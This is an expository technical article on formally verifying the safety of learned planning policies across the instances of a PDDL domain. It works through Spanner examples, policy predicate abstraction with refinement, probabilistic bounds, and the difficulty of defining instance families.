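# Verifying Learned Planning Policies Across All Instances of a PDDL Domain

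## Planning domains, problem instances and learned policies

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. Researchers usually describe the situation, actions and goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, an introduction to the language, PDDL was developed mainly to make the International Planning Competition possible. The competition compares planning systems on benchmark problems, so they must all be able to read the same problem descriptions.

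A conventional planner solves one problem at a time, by search. A newer approach is to train a policy, a function that chooses the next action in each state. Researchers hope that one trained policy will work on every problem of a given kind, including problems far larger than those in the training set. Testing the policy on a sample of problems shows only how it performs on that sample. Verification requires a proof that the policy never reaches a forbidden state on any problem of that kind, including problems that nobody has written down yet.

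### Domains, instances and grounding

A PDDL description consists of a domain and an instance. The domain defines the predicates and action schemas that all problems of one kind share. Predicates express properties of objects and relations between them, and action schemas describe actions with variables in place of objects. The instance adds a finite set of objects, an initial state and a goal.

The Spanner domain, a benchmark from the competition's 2023 learning track, is small enough to follow by hand. A man starts in a shed and walks along a one-way path to a gate. Spanners lie along the path, and at the gate there are loose nuts, all of which he has to tighten. Each spanner works only once. The domain has six predicates (`at`, `carrying`, `useable`, `link`, `loose` and `tightened`) and three action schemas. In PDDL the schema for walking looks like this:

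```
(:action walk
  :parameters (?start ?end - location ?m - man)
  :precondition (and (at ?m ?start) (link ?start ?end))
  :effect (and (at ?m ?end) (not (at ?m ?start))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables. The precondition must hold before the action, and the effect lists what the action makes true and, after `not`, what it makes false. The schema `pickup_spanner` requires the man and a spanner to be at the same location, and afterwards he carries the spanner. The schema `tighten_nut` requires him to be at the same location as a loose nut and to carry a useable spanner. The action tightens the nut and makes the spanner no longer useable. The links run only towards the gate, so no action takes him back.

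*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example instance with nine objects: a man called bob, two spanners, two nuts and four locations. The path runs from the shed through location1 and location2 to the gate. Location1 and location2 each have one spanner, and both nuts are at the gate. The initial state lists only true facts, and any fact it omits counts as false.

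Grounding means replacing the variables by the objects of one instance. From the predicate `at` it produces ground atoms such as `at(bob, gate)`, each true or false in a given state, and from the schema `walk` it produces ground actions such as `walk(shed, location1, bob)`. If every variable takes only objects of the right type, the example has 44 ground atoms and 40 ground actions, though many of the actions (walking from the gate to the shed, for instance) can never happen. A state is the set of ground atoms that are true in it. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all the atoms that the precondition requires and none that it forbids, and the next state is then

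*s′* = (*s* \ Eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ Eff⁺(*a*),

that is, *s* without the atoms that the action makes false and with those that it makes true. A plan is a sequence of ground actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. In the example the shortest plan has seven actions: three walks, two pickups and two tightenings.

Bob can reach 20 states in this instance. One is the goal state, he can still reach the goal from ten others, and the remaining nine are dead ends, from which he cannot reach the goal. He enters a dead end as soon as he leaves location1 without the spanner there, because he can then collect only one spanner for two nuts.

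### How one policy can run on every instance

A plan names particular objects, so it is useful only for its own instance. A policy can avoid this. Stein and colleagues describe a good strategy for Spanner without naming any object: walk from the shed to the gate, pick up every spanner on the way, and tighten each nut with a different spanner. A general policy is one that can run on every instance of a domain.

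An ordinary fully connected neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but the number of atoms and actions varies with the instance. Two designs avoid this problem.

*ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) builds a separate network for each instance but uses the same learned weights in all of them. An ASNet (Action Schema Network) alternates between action layers, with one small module per ground action, and proposition layers, with one module per ground atom. Each module turns an input vector *u* into an output *f*(*Wu* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned weights and *f* is a fixed nonlinear function. An action module takes as input the outputs of the proposition modules for the atoms in its action's precondition or effect. For tightening nut1 with spanner1 at the gate, there are six such atoms: the man is at the gate, the nut is at the gate, the man carries the spanner,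 the spanner is useable, the nut is loose, and the nut is tightened. Every `tighten_nut` action in every Spanner instance has the same six kinds of atom in the same order, so all of these actions can share one *W* and *b* per layer.

Atoms are less regular than actions, because the number of actions that involve an atom depends on the instance. The atom `useable(spanner1)` occurs in one feasible tightening action per nut, so in two actions in the example and eleven in an instance with eleven nuts. Toyer and colleagues therefore pool the outputs of actions that come from the same schema and involve the atom in the same role. Pooling, for example by taking the maximum, turns any number of vectors into one of fixed length. The network can then grow with the instance while using the same set of weights. Its last layer gives a probability for each action. They train the weights by having the network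 imitate a conventional planner on a handful of small problems.

The other design is a graph neural network (GNN), which passes messages along the connections between objects. In the version that Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, trained, each object has a vector of 64 numbers. The network then runs 30 rounds of the following procedure:

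1. For each true atom, a small network that belongs to the atom's predicate reads the vectors of the objects in it and computes a message for each of them. The atom `link(shed, location1)` produces one message for the shed and one for location1.
2. Each object merges its incoming messages into a single vector, by a smooth version of the maximum, and another small network uses the result to update the object's own vector.

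After the last round, the network sums over all objects and computes one number, *V*(*s*), which estimates how far the state *s* is from the goal. The policy greedily picks the state with the lowest value among those that one action can reach. The network has one message network per predicate, and the domain fixes the predicates, so it can compute *V*(*s*) for any number of objects. But the number of rounds is also fixed, and a network with 30 rounds cannot measure distances longer than 30 steps.

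Both designs let the policy run on a large instance, but neither gives any assurance that its choices there will be good. *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) describes the procedure as inductive, since a policy that solves a small set of training instances is expected to solve the whole class. It adds that the policy can sometimes be shown to be correct, but that this is not guaranteed.

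### The two verification questions

We can use one definition for all these policies to state what must be proved. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) defines a policy π as a set of allowed transitions (*s*, *t*) from state *s* to state *t*. A greedy network without ties allows one transition per state, while other policies may allow several. A π-trajectory is a sequence of states in which π allows every transition.

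Verification needs two more ingredients. The start condition is a formula that describes the states in which execution may begin; in work on general policies this is simply the initial state of each instance. The unsafety condition is a formula that describes the states that the policy must never reach. There are then two questions:

- For one instance *P*: is there a π-trajectory in *P* that begins in a state satisfying the start condition and ends in a state satisfying the unsafety condition?
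- For a family *Q* of instances of the same domain: does *Q* contain any instance *P* with such a trajectory?

The policy is safe on the instance, or on the family, if the answer is no.

Both questions concern reachability, which makes them harder than questions about single decisions. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools for learned policies are step-wise. They check whether the policy selects an unsafe action in a given state, without considering future dynamics. Such a check would be of little use in Spanner unless someone first worked out which steps make the goal unreachable. Walking past a spanner is harmless if enough of them lie ahead. If not, the goal becomes unreachable, but the failure only shows when the man runs out of spanners at the gate.

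The state space of a single instance is finite, so the first question can always be answered in principle, and some methods do so without listing every state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes one that computes an over-approximation of the set of states the policy can reach and checks that it contains no unsafe state.

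The family question is a different matter, because so little stays constant across instances. Compare the example with an instance that has the same four locations but eleven nuts and eleven spanners:

- The objects change in number and in name, from nine to 27.
- The states change with them, since the number of ground atoms rises from 44 to 152 and every state is a subset of those atoms.
- The available actions multiply: with all spanners in hand at the gate, bob has four possible tightenings in the small instance and 121 in the large one, and no limit holds for the family as a whole.
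- The network's input grows with the number of objects and atoms, and in the case of an ASNet so does the network, which means that a proof about the computation on one instance says nothing directly about the next.
- The shortest plan grows from seven actions to 25, so that a policy has more occasions to go wrong.

Even the unsafety condition is harder to write for the whole family than for a single instance. A Spanner state is a dead end if there are more loose nuts than usable spanners that the man carries or can still reach. For the two-nut instance, a finite formula over the 44 atoms can express this. For the family, the condition has to compare two unbounded counts and follow a path of any length. The family itself also needs a description, which PDDL cannot express. Stein and colleagues point out that a family is usually defined only by a fixed collection of instances or by the code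 of a program that generates them.

Checking the instances in order of size will eventually find a bad one if the family contains any. If it contains none, the search never ends, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a bad instance exists.

### Closed, safe and acyclic

Never reaching a dead end is not the same as reaching the goal. A policy that left bob standing in the shed for good would be perfectly safe. Bonet and Geffner work out exactly what has to be added. Call a state alive if it is reachable and is neither a goal state nor a dead end. A policy π is

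- closed if it allows at least one transition from every alive state that it reaches,
- safe if it reaches no dead end,
- acyclic if no π-trajectory from the initial state goes on forever.

The third property is called acyclicity because each instance has finitely many states, so a trajectory that never stops must revisit one. Bonet and Geffner say that π solves an instance if every trajectory that follows π for as long as possible is finite and ends in a goal state. They prove that a policy solves an instance exactly when it is closed, safe and acyclic in that instance, and that it solves a family exactly when it has all three properties in every instance of the family.

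If a policy is closed, safe and acyclic, every trajectory that follows it from the initial state ends in a goal state. The trajectory must stop because the policy is acyclic. It cannot stop in an alive state, because a closed policy would allow another step, or in a dead end, because the policy is safe. Conversely, a policy that lacks one of these properties has a trajectory that gets stuck in an alive state, enters a dead end or runs forever, and so does not end in a goal.

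How hard it is to establish each property depends on the domain and the policy. In Spanner, every policy is acyclic because walking forward, picking up a spanner and tightening a nut are all irreversible. A greedy network is also closed, since every alive state has at least one successor and the network picks the one it ranks highest. Proving a greedy network correct in Spanner therefore only requires proving that it is safe.

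The reverse holds in a variant that Ståhlberg and colleagues call Spanner\*, in which the man can also walk backwards. He can always return for a spanner that he missed, so there are no dead ends and every policy is safe, but a policy can still fail by making him walk back and forth. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained a network on instances with 6 to 33 objects and tested it on 41 instances with 22 to 320 objects. The greedy policy solved 24 of them, and 30 when it was forbidden to revisit states. By the theorem, a greedy policy that fails in Spanner\* must revisit states, unless the limit of 1,000 steps stops it first. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the failures to distance. The network must determine which way the nearest spanner or the gate lies, and in large instances these can be further away than it can measure in its 30 rounds.

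### A policy that fails at eleven nuts

A policy for the original, one-way Spanner domain could have the man collect spanners until he holds ten, ignore any others, walk to the gate and tighten nuts for as long as he has usable spanners. The family here is all instances with at least as many spanners as nuts, the same constraint that Stein and colleagues use.

This policy is safe on every instance with up to ten nuts. If there are ten spanners or fewer, the man picks up all of them, which is enough by assumption, and if there are more, he arrives with ten. The policy is also closed and acyclic, so it solves all of these instances. There are infinitely many of them because the path can be arbitrarily long.

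The policy fails on an instance with eleven nuts and eleven spanners. The man picks up ten spanners and leaves the last one on the ground. Once he walks away from it, he is in a dead end, although he may still walk a long way and tighten ten nuts. The policy eventually reaches a dead end on every instance with more than ten nuts. Separate safety proofs for a thousand instances with ten nuts or fewer would all be correct but would not reveal this problem.

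The example is artificial, and nobody could read a limit of ten off a neural network's weights, but the sizes are realistic. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies in Classical Planning*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) trained GNN policies for Spanner on instances with 6 to 22 objects. With one man and at least two locations, an instance of that size has at most 19 nuts and spanners, and therefore at most nine nuts, so the ten-spanner policy would solve every training instance. It might also solve all the instances used to choose among the trained networks. Those had 22 to 28 objects, and whether any had more than ten nuts depends on how the generator divided up the objects.

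The final test would expose a policy that stops collecting at ten spanners. Aichmüller and colleagues tested on 90 instances with up to 833 objects, and their best policy solved all 90. This is strong evidence that the policy has no limit near ten, but it is not evidence against a limit of five hundred, because even an instance with 833 objects has fewer than 420 nuts and so needs fewer than 420 spanners.

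Dead ends are a practical concern for these networks too. The policy of Aichmüller and colleagues chooses among states that a short search has found several steps ahead, rather than among single actions. In Spanner, jumping to the farthest spanner skips the nearer ones, which often makes the goal unreachable. To help the network tell near from far, they added nodes to its input that mark how many steps ahead each candidate lies. Without these nodes, the policy solved all 30 medium instances and 29 of the 30 hard ones, which are the largest, but only 27 of the 30 easy ones. Success on large instances therefore does not prove success on small ones, because failures need not begin at one size and continue above it, as they do with the ten-spanner policy.

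## Verification experiments on a single instance

The 90 test runs of Aichmüller and colleagues are weak evidence about larger Spanner instances, but each successful run verifies the policy on its own instance. Actions in Spanner are deterministic and every instance has one initial state, so a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state has exactly one run per instance. Verifying the policy on an instance therefore only requires running it and checking that it reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe state. If a state repeats, the policy will loop forever. The check needs one decision per step and works for any kind of network because it does not examine the network's internals.

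Verification becomes hard when a policy has many possible runs on one instance, either because the start condition describes a large set of states or because actions have uncertain outcomes. When each of 20 successive actions can succeed or fail, there are 2²⁰ runs, about a million, and a safety proof has to cover them all. A program can save work by storing the states it has already visited, but this uses memory.

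*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) includes both easy and hard cases for verifying a policy by running it from every start state. In Racetrack, where a car must not hit a wall, actions were deterministic and there were 1,000 random start states. A program that ran the policy from each of them finished in under a second. The same program ran out of its 4 GB of memory on variants of Blocksworld, a sliding-tile puzzle and a small Transport domain. The start condition for six blocks describes only 202 states, but moves can fail, and each failure raises a cost counter for the block, which multiplies the reachable states. In Transport, the start condition alone describes more than 11.7 million states. For such cases, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann proposed policy predicate abstraction (PPA), which they and others at Saarland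 University have since extended several times.

### Policy predicate abstraction on a small example

PPA represents an instance as a fixed list of bounded integer variables. The network has one input per variable and one output per action label, and it selects the label with the highest output. Each label has one or more operators. An operator consists of a guard, which determines when it can occur, and an update, which determines how it changes the variables. Two operators with the same label can model an uncertain outcome, such as a move that either succeeds or fails.

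A reduced Spanner instance has three spanners, two nuts, and a gate one step from the shed. Any spanner that bob is not carrying is in the shed. Two variables are enough to describe the state. The variable *g* is 1 if bob is at the gate and 0 if he is in the shed, and *c* is the number of spanners he carries, from 0 to 3. The action `pickup` has the guard *g* = 0 and *c* ≤ 2 and raises *c* by one. The action `walk` has the guard *g* = 0 and sets *g* to 1. The start condition is *g* = 0, so bob may begin with any number of spanners. The unsafety condition is *g* = 1 and *c* ≤ 1, because bob then has too few spanners for the two nuts and cannot return to the shed.

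A very small network gives `pickup` the score 3 − *c* and `walk` the score *c*, where *c* is the number of spanners bob is carrying. Bob therefore picks up a spanner when he has fewer than two and walks when he has two or three. With only eight states, it is easy to see that the policy is safe, but the example can still illustrate every step of the method.

A predicate is a linear constraint on the variables, and an abstract state is the set of all states that share the same truth value for each predicate. With *k* predicates there are at most 2^*k* abstract states. If the only predicate so far is *g* ≥ 1, there are two abstract states, "shed" and "gate", with four states each.

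Next come the transitions between abstract states. PPA includes a transition from *A* to *A*′ under a label *l* if at least one state *s* in *A* meets three conditions: an operator with label *l* is applicable in *s*, the network chooses *l* in *s*, and the update leads from *s* to a state in *A*′. Such a state is a witness for the transition. To look for one, PPA passes a formula to an SMT solver (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that searches for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetical constraints. For `walk` from "shed" to "gate" the formula is the conjunction of these lines:

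```
0 ≤ c ≤ 3,  g = 0          bob is in the shed
g′ = 1                     he is at the gate afterwards
n1 = 3 − c,  n2 = c        the scores of pickup and walk
n2 > n1                    the network chooses walk
```

The solver can satisfy it with *c* = 2, so the transition exists. A realistic network adds a constraint for every hidden neuron. The networks in these experiments use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(*x*, 0), so the solver has to consider two cases per neuron. The largest networks in the 2022 study have 128 hidden neurons and therefore up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases.

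PPA then searches forward from every abstract state that contains a start state. If no abstract state it reaches contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe, because every real run of the policy corresponds to a path of abstract transitions. The search can also find an abstract path to an unsafe state when the policy is safe. This happens in the example, where "gate" is reachable from "shed" and contains unsafe states.

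Such a path is spurious if no real run of the policy corresponds to it. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated both the check and the repair by adapting a standard technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Their algorithm first ignores the network and looks for any real path with the same operators. Here it might find that bob starts with *c* = 0, walks, and arrives in an unsafe state. If there were no such path, the algorithm would trace the failed condition backwards along the abstract path and add the resulting constraints as predicates. It then runs the network along the real path. At *c* = 0 the scores are 3 for `pickup` and 0 for `walk`, so the policy would not choose `walk`, and the abstract path is spurious.

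The cause is that "shed" lumps together states in which the network makes different choices. The refinement step compares the state in which the network did not walk, *c* = 0, with the witness in which it did, *c* = 2, and adds a predicate that separates them: *c* < 2. (Had the solver returned *c* = 3 as its witness, the new predicate would have been *c* < 3, and another round would have been necessary.) The two predicates give four abstract states, and PPA repeats its queries:

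| From | Action | To | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| shed, *c* < 2 | `pickup` | shed, *c* < 2 | *c* = 0 |
| shed, *c* < 2 | `pickup` | shed, *c* ≥ 2 | *c* = 1 |
| shed, *c* < 2 | `walk` | gate, *c* < 2 (unsafe) | none |
| shed, *c* ≥ 2 | `pickup` | shed, *c* ≥ 2 | none |
| shed, *c* ≥ 2 | `walk` | gate, *c* ≥ 2 | *c* = 2 |

The search no longer reaches the unsafe abstract state, which proves the policy safe from all four start states. Ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy, would keep the transition in the third row because the domain allows bob to leave with one spanner.

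Queries about the network take most of the effort, so PPA tries faster tests first. One leaves out the network and checks whether any state in *A* has a transition to *A*′ under any policy. If none does, PPA doesn't need to query the network. Another test treats the integer variables as real numbers so that PPA can use Marabou, a solver specialised in ReLU networks. If there is no solution in real numbers, there is none in integers either. In the third row of the table, though, *c* = 1.75 is a solution in real numbers, with a score of 1.25 for `pickup` and 1.75 for `walk`. Bob can only carry a whole number of spanners, so PPA splits the query into the cases *c* ≤ 1 and *c* ≥ 2. In the first case the network always scores `pickup` higher, and the second contradicts *c* < 2, so the transition does not exist. This splitting, known as branch and bound, gives exact answers without the slower general-purpose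 solver.

Vinzent and colleagues (2023) prove that the refinement loop always ends with a correct verdict. The loop ends because each round separates at least two states that the abstraction had treated alike, and an instance has finitely many states. The theorem gives no useful bound on the running time, because in the worst case the loop continues until the abstraction distinguishes every state from every other.

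### Results from 2022 to 2024

In the first experiments, Vinzent and colleagues (2022) supplied the predicates themselves. Each predicate compared a single variable with a threshold, and they added thresholds until the abstraction distinguished every state. They trained separate networks for each instance, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. A state was unsafe if it had too many blocks on the table, a tile in a forbidden position, or a truck on a bridge with too heavy a load. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

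In Blocksworld, PPA proved the policies safe from every start state once the predicates captured everything except the cost counters. In the sliding tiles domain, it proved them safe from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the abstraction was as detailed as the instance itself. PPA is slow with few predicates, because each query covers a large region of the network's inputs and takes long to answer, and also with many, because the number of abstract states grows very large. Between these extremes, it was sometimes faster than ordinary predicate abstraction without a policy, because a fixed policy visits only part of the state space.

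The study also tried bounded-length verification, in which the solver looks for an unsafe run of one step, then two, and so on. The formula includes a copy of the network for every step. With six blocks, the solver reached six steps for the smallest network and four for the largest before time ran out. It found some short unsafe runs, including a two-step run in the sliding-tile puzzle after 73 seconds, but this method cannot prove a policy safe for runs of every length.

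*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* criticized PPA for needing full access to the network, a formal model of the problem, and predicates supplied from outside. Automatic refinement removed the need for supplied predicates. Starting without predicates, the 2023 version proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found unsafe runs for six, and hit the limits on the other seven. For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues (2023) encoded the same networks as ordinary constraints for nuXmv, a general-purpose verification tool. Its algorithms found unsafe runs for the same six policies, sometimes much faster, but proved no policy safe.

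Researchers still choose predicates by trial and error. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) restricted new predicates to the variables that influence the network's decision near the witness. This sometimes helped, but none of their variants was clearly the best.

A more serious weakness was that a policy could count as safe because it got stuck, since the networks could choose inapplicable actions, which ended the run. In Bonet and Geffner's terms, such a policy would be safe but not closed. The usual remedy is applicability filtering, in which the policy takes the highest-scoring applicable action. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extended PPA to such policies. The formula then has to state that every other action either scores lower or is inapplicable, which greatly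 increases the number of cases. A direct encoding handled only the smallest instances. Better encodings reduced the time for one four-block proof from 41,459 seconds to 40.

The 2023 study had proved two of the sliding-tile policies safe, those with 32 and 64 neurons per layer that ignore move costs, but with the filter both turned out to be unsafe. Vinzent and Hoffmann attribute the earlier verdict on the 32-neuron policy to stalling and presume the same of the other cases. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, later left out the sliding-tile benchmark because its networks never reached the goal. So at least two of the 14 proofs from 2023 concern policies that avoided the unsafe states without reaching the goal. Even with the filter, PPA proves only safety, and Vinzent and Hoffmann list a guarantee of reaching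 the goal as future work.

### Policies that are easier to verify

PPA needs a solver that can determine whether the policy chooses a given action somewhere in a given region of states, but the policy need not be a neural network. Jain and colleagues used PPA to verify tree ensembles, which score each action by summing the outputs of several decision trees. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box, defined by lower and upper limits on the variables, and a solver called Veritas searches through combinations of boxes.

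Veritas accepts only boxes as conditions, but PPA also needs conditions such as *y* = *x* + 3. Jain and colleagues solved this by adding trees to the ensemble that lower the score of the action in question whenever a state violates the condition. The reduction is large enough that the action cannot have the highest score in such a state, so any state the solver finds in which it does have the highest score satisfies the condition.

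The tree ensembles were trained to imitate neural networks and compared with them on Blocksworld, Transport and Beluga, a logistics problem from Airbus in which parts arrive by plane and have to reach a factory in the right order. In most cases the ensembles performed about as well as the networks, and they were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. PPA proved some ensembles safe within seconds but could not finish verifying the corresponding networks in 12 hours. Part of this speedup comes from the trees rather than from PPA, since nuXmv also performed much better on the ensembles than on the networks. On Beluga and a modified Transport domain, some of nuXmv's algorithms beat PPA once applicability filtering was on.

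The same study also applied PPA to real-valued rather than integer variables, using a robot with distance sensors that must not drive into an obstacle *K* steps ahead. For a safe network, the verification time did not change as *K* grew, because PPA found the same small reason for safety each time.

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, kept the layered structure of a neural network but replaced the arithmetic in its hidden neurons with logic. The first layer of a formula neural network turns the state into true-or-false facts such as *x* = 3 or *y* ≤ 5. Each hidden neuron then computes the conjunction or disjunction of some of these facts, and the output layer adds up weights for the neurons that are true. Putrich and colleagues trained such networks to imitate ordinary ones on 26 benchmarks and allowed 24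 hours and 16 GB of memory for each verification.

PPA was conclusive for five of the 26 original networks, 12 of the formula networks trained to copy the teacher's choice of action, and 16 of those trained to copy the teacher's scores for all actions. The largest reduction in time was from 22,528 seconds to 43. Taking the facts in the first layer from conditions in the problem description helped because it made the learned formulas several times shorter.

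Most of the new verdicts were negative. Among the networks that copied scores, PPA proved four safe and 12 unsafe; four of the original networks had also been proved safe. With the shorter formulas, score-copying networks reached the goal in only 57% of simulated runs on average, against 83% for their teachers. Networks that copied only the choice of action nearly matched their teachers, at 82%, but PPA proved just one of them safe. Sampled runs showed that 18 of the 21 original networks that had exhausted the time limit were unsafe. Formula networks therefore make verification much faster, but the experiments do not show that they make safe and useful policies more common.

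### Bounding the probability of an unsafe state

A policy may be judged unsafe because of a run that hardly ever happens. If a block can slip from the gripper at every step, some run will put too many blocks on the table, whatever the policy does. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) therefore present an algorithm that decides whether the policy can reach an unsafe state with a probability greater than a given threshold *p*. The algorithm assumes the worst start state and the worst resolution of any uncertainty that has no known probabilities.

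Each abstract transition now leads to a probability distribution over abstract states, but computing the transitions takes little more time than before because an action usually has few possible outcomes. Finding counterexamples is harder because a single unsafe path no longer refutes the bound. The algorithm has to collect unsafe paths until their probabilities add up to more than *p*.

The algorithm can also report a false violation by adding the probabilities of paths from different start states. Suppose that the bound *p* on the unsafety probability is 0.3 and that the algorithm has found two abstract paths with a probability of 0.2 each. Together they exceed the bound. But if each path is possible only from a different start state, no start state has an unsafety probability of 0.4. The algorithm must then add predicates that separate the two start states and try again.

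Repeating this for different values of *p* produces an interval that contains the true worst-case probability. Vinzent and colleagues tested the algorithm on 32 combinations of instance and policy, and it finished 16 within the usual limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. For one network for four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the worst-case probability is between 0.17 and 0.19. In ten of the 16 finished cases, the lower bound was at least 0.95, so the policy is almost certainly unsafe in the worst case. Where the algorithm did not finish, it still returned an interval, but many were as wide as 0.1 to 1. Five general probabilistic model checkers, which have no special support for neural networks, solved only one of the 32 cases between them.

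### More start states, but no new objects

PPA can cover very large sets of initial states. The start condition in Transport includes every way of placing a truck and 15 packages on the near side of the bridge, and PPA treats them together, without listing them. This is generalisation across instances only in a limited sense, because although each initial state would belong to a different instance in PDDL, all of them have the same 10 locations and 15 packages.

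Adding an object changes the problem that PPA receives. In the Blocksworld encoding of Vinzent and colleagues (2022), every block has one variable for its position and another for whether anything is on top of it. Two more variables record whether the hand is empty and how many blocks are on the table. There is one action label per block and one for the table. Excluding the cost counters, six blocks require 14 variables and seven labels, and eight blocks require 18 and nine. A network for six blocks has no inputs for the position of a seventh block and no output for moving it, so the experiments with four, six and eight blocks use different networks.

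The restriction is less visible when an encoding counts objects instead of naming them. The Transport encoding has a variable for the number of packages at each location, so its network could also take a state with 16 packages as input, but the proof would not apply because it covers only values within the original bounds. PPA also proved the small Spanner network safe only for two nuts, using the predicate *c* < 2. The network can run unchanged with three nuts, but bob still sets off with two spanners and reaches a dead end.

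One could extend the method by making the number of nuts a variable between 0 and 3 and letting the start condition allow every value. A single verification would then cover four sizes. But the variable still needs an upper bound, and a larger bound means more states and possibly more predicates. PPA could cover a finite part of an instance family this way, but not a family whose instances can be arbitrarily large.

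General policies such as GNNs and ASNets can run on instances of any size, and PPA could in principle verify them one instance at a time, because the abstraction works for any policy for which a solver can answer the transition queries. None of the experiments above verifies such a policy. In 2023 Vinzent and colleagues named support for graph neural networks as a major step still to be taken. Three years later, the probabilistic version of PPA still used feed-forward networks with two hidden layers.

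Network size is one difficulty. The largest network in the 2022 and 2023 experiments has 128 hidden neurons. On the nine-object Spanner instance, the GNN of Ståhlberg and colleagues computes 17,280 intermediate numbers (64 per object in each of 30 rounds), not counting the small networks that produce the messages. An ASNet for the same instance would have 84 modules per pair of layers. The GNN's smooth maximum is another difficulty because it is not piecewise linear, and Marabou's speed in those experiments depends on ReLU networks.

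### Repeating the verification for each instance

Without a proof for the whole family of instances, the fallback is to verify the general policy on each instance before using it there. If actions are deterministic and the initial state is known, this takes almost no computation beyond running the policy. The policy proposes a plan, a program checks it, and a conventional planner can take over if the check fails. A successful check guarantees that the plan works, but not that the policy will succeed on the next instance. The policy's failures do no harm as long as only plans that pass the check are executed.

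With many start states or uncertain outcomes, the cost rises steeply. Vinzent and colleagues (2023) report the following times, in seconds, for Blocksworld policies that ignore move costs:

| Blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 13.4 | 81.9 |
| 6 | 255.3 | 280.7 | 5,934.2 |
| 8 | 29,155.7 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |

For the smallest networks, verification time increased by a factor of 30 from four to six blocks and by a factor of 114 from six to eight, reaching about eight hours. The table covers nine separately trained networks rather than one general policy, so it gives only a rough idea of how verification time would grow. The results also predate applicability filtering. With filtering, PPA could not verify any of the three eight-block policies in the table within the limits.

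Whether such times are acceptable depends on how often the instance recurs. Putrich and colleagues justify choosing a separate policy for every instance by arguing that each policy will be run many times, from many initial states. A day of computation could be acceptable for a factory whose layout never changes. But people train general policies for settings where new instances keep arriving and the policy should act on them without delay. Each proof would then be used only once, and the policy could not act until the proof was complete. Even on a fixed set of objects, a new start condition requires another run of PPA.

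Little of the work carries over from one instance to the next. The predicates refer to the variables of one instance, such as the position of its fifth block, and the solver's answers apply to one network with a fixed number of inputs. Proofs for individual instances also do not prove the result for all instances, as the example of the policy that stops collecting at ten spanners showed. A negative verdict is more informative, because one real unsafe run on any instance proves that the policy is not safe across the whole family.

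## Stating which instances a guarantee covers

An unsafe run counts against a policy only if its instance belongs to the family the guarantee covers, and a PDDL domain file does not specify that family. The file allows any finite set of objects, with any initial state and goal that use its predicates. The Spanner file, for example, allows links back to the shed, nuts scattered along the path, and ten nuts with a single spanner.

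Researchers know from sources other than the domain file that such instances are not intended. *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* states that most competition domains come with a generator, a program that produces new instances for given parameter values. The generator's code implicitly contains constraints on the instances. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024) point out in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* that other constraints exist only in natural-language descriptions or as unspoken conventions. Anyone making a claim about a domain therefore has to refer to "the set of instances that can be generated by generator X", as Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) put it in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*.

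### Instances that nobody intends

Geffner and Bonet give two examples of states that fit a domain file but correspond to nothing real. Trying to avoid the problem by defining the family as everything that fits the file would include such states.

In Blocksworld, where a robot hand stacks blocks into towers, an initial state can have block A on B, B on C, and C on A. The hand can only pick up a clear block, one with nothing on top, and none of these three is clear. If the goal requires A to be on the table, the initial state is a dead end. Every policy is then unsafe on this instance, and therefore on any family that contains it.

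In Logistics, where trucks and airplanes deliver packages, an initial state can place a package both in an airplane and at a location on the ground. A policy may then succeed when it should not, by flying the airplane to the destination and unloading the package there. This makes the goal true, although the package is still at the other location.

Haslum and Corrêa (2024), in *The Universal PDDL Domain*, extend the argument to a domain whose instances include every propositional (grounded) planning problem. The objects in each instance are the ground actions and ground atoms of another problem. Atoms in the initial state describe those actions; for example, `pre(a, p)` means that action *a* has the precondition *p*. The only action schema, `apply`, takes one of the action objects, checks its preconditions and carries out its effects. The nine-object Spanner instance, with 44 ground atoms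 and 40 ground actions, becomes an instance with 84 objects, and the same rewriting works for Blocksworld or any other domain. A policy that solved every solvable instance of this domain would therefore be a planner for all solvable propositional problems. Haslum and Corrêa conclude that generalized planning is futile in general if a domain includes every instance that fits its PDDL file.

### What first-order logic cannot express

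One remedy is to add a formula that describes the legal initial states. First-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists" over objects, can express the condition in the Logistics example that no package is both in a vehicle and at a location. But it can't fully describe the legal states of Blocksworld, where blocks must not form rings. Separate formulas can forbid a block from being on itself, two blocks from being on each other, and rings of three, but rings can have any length and a formula has to be finite.

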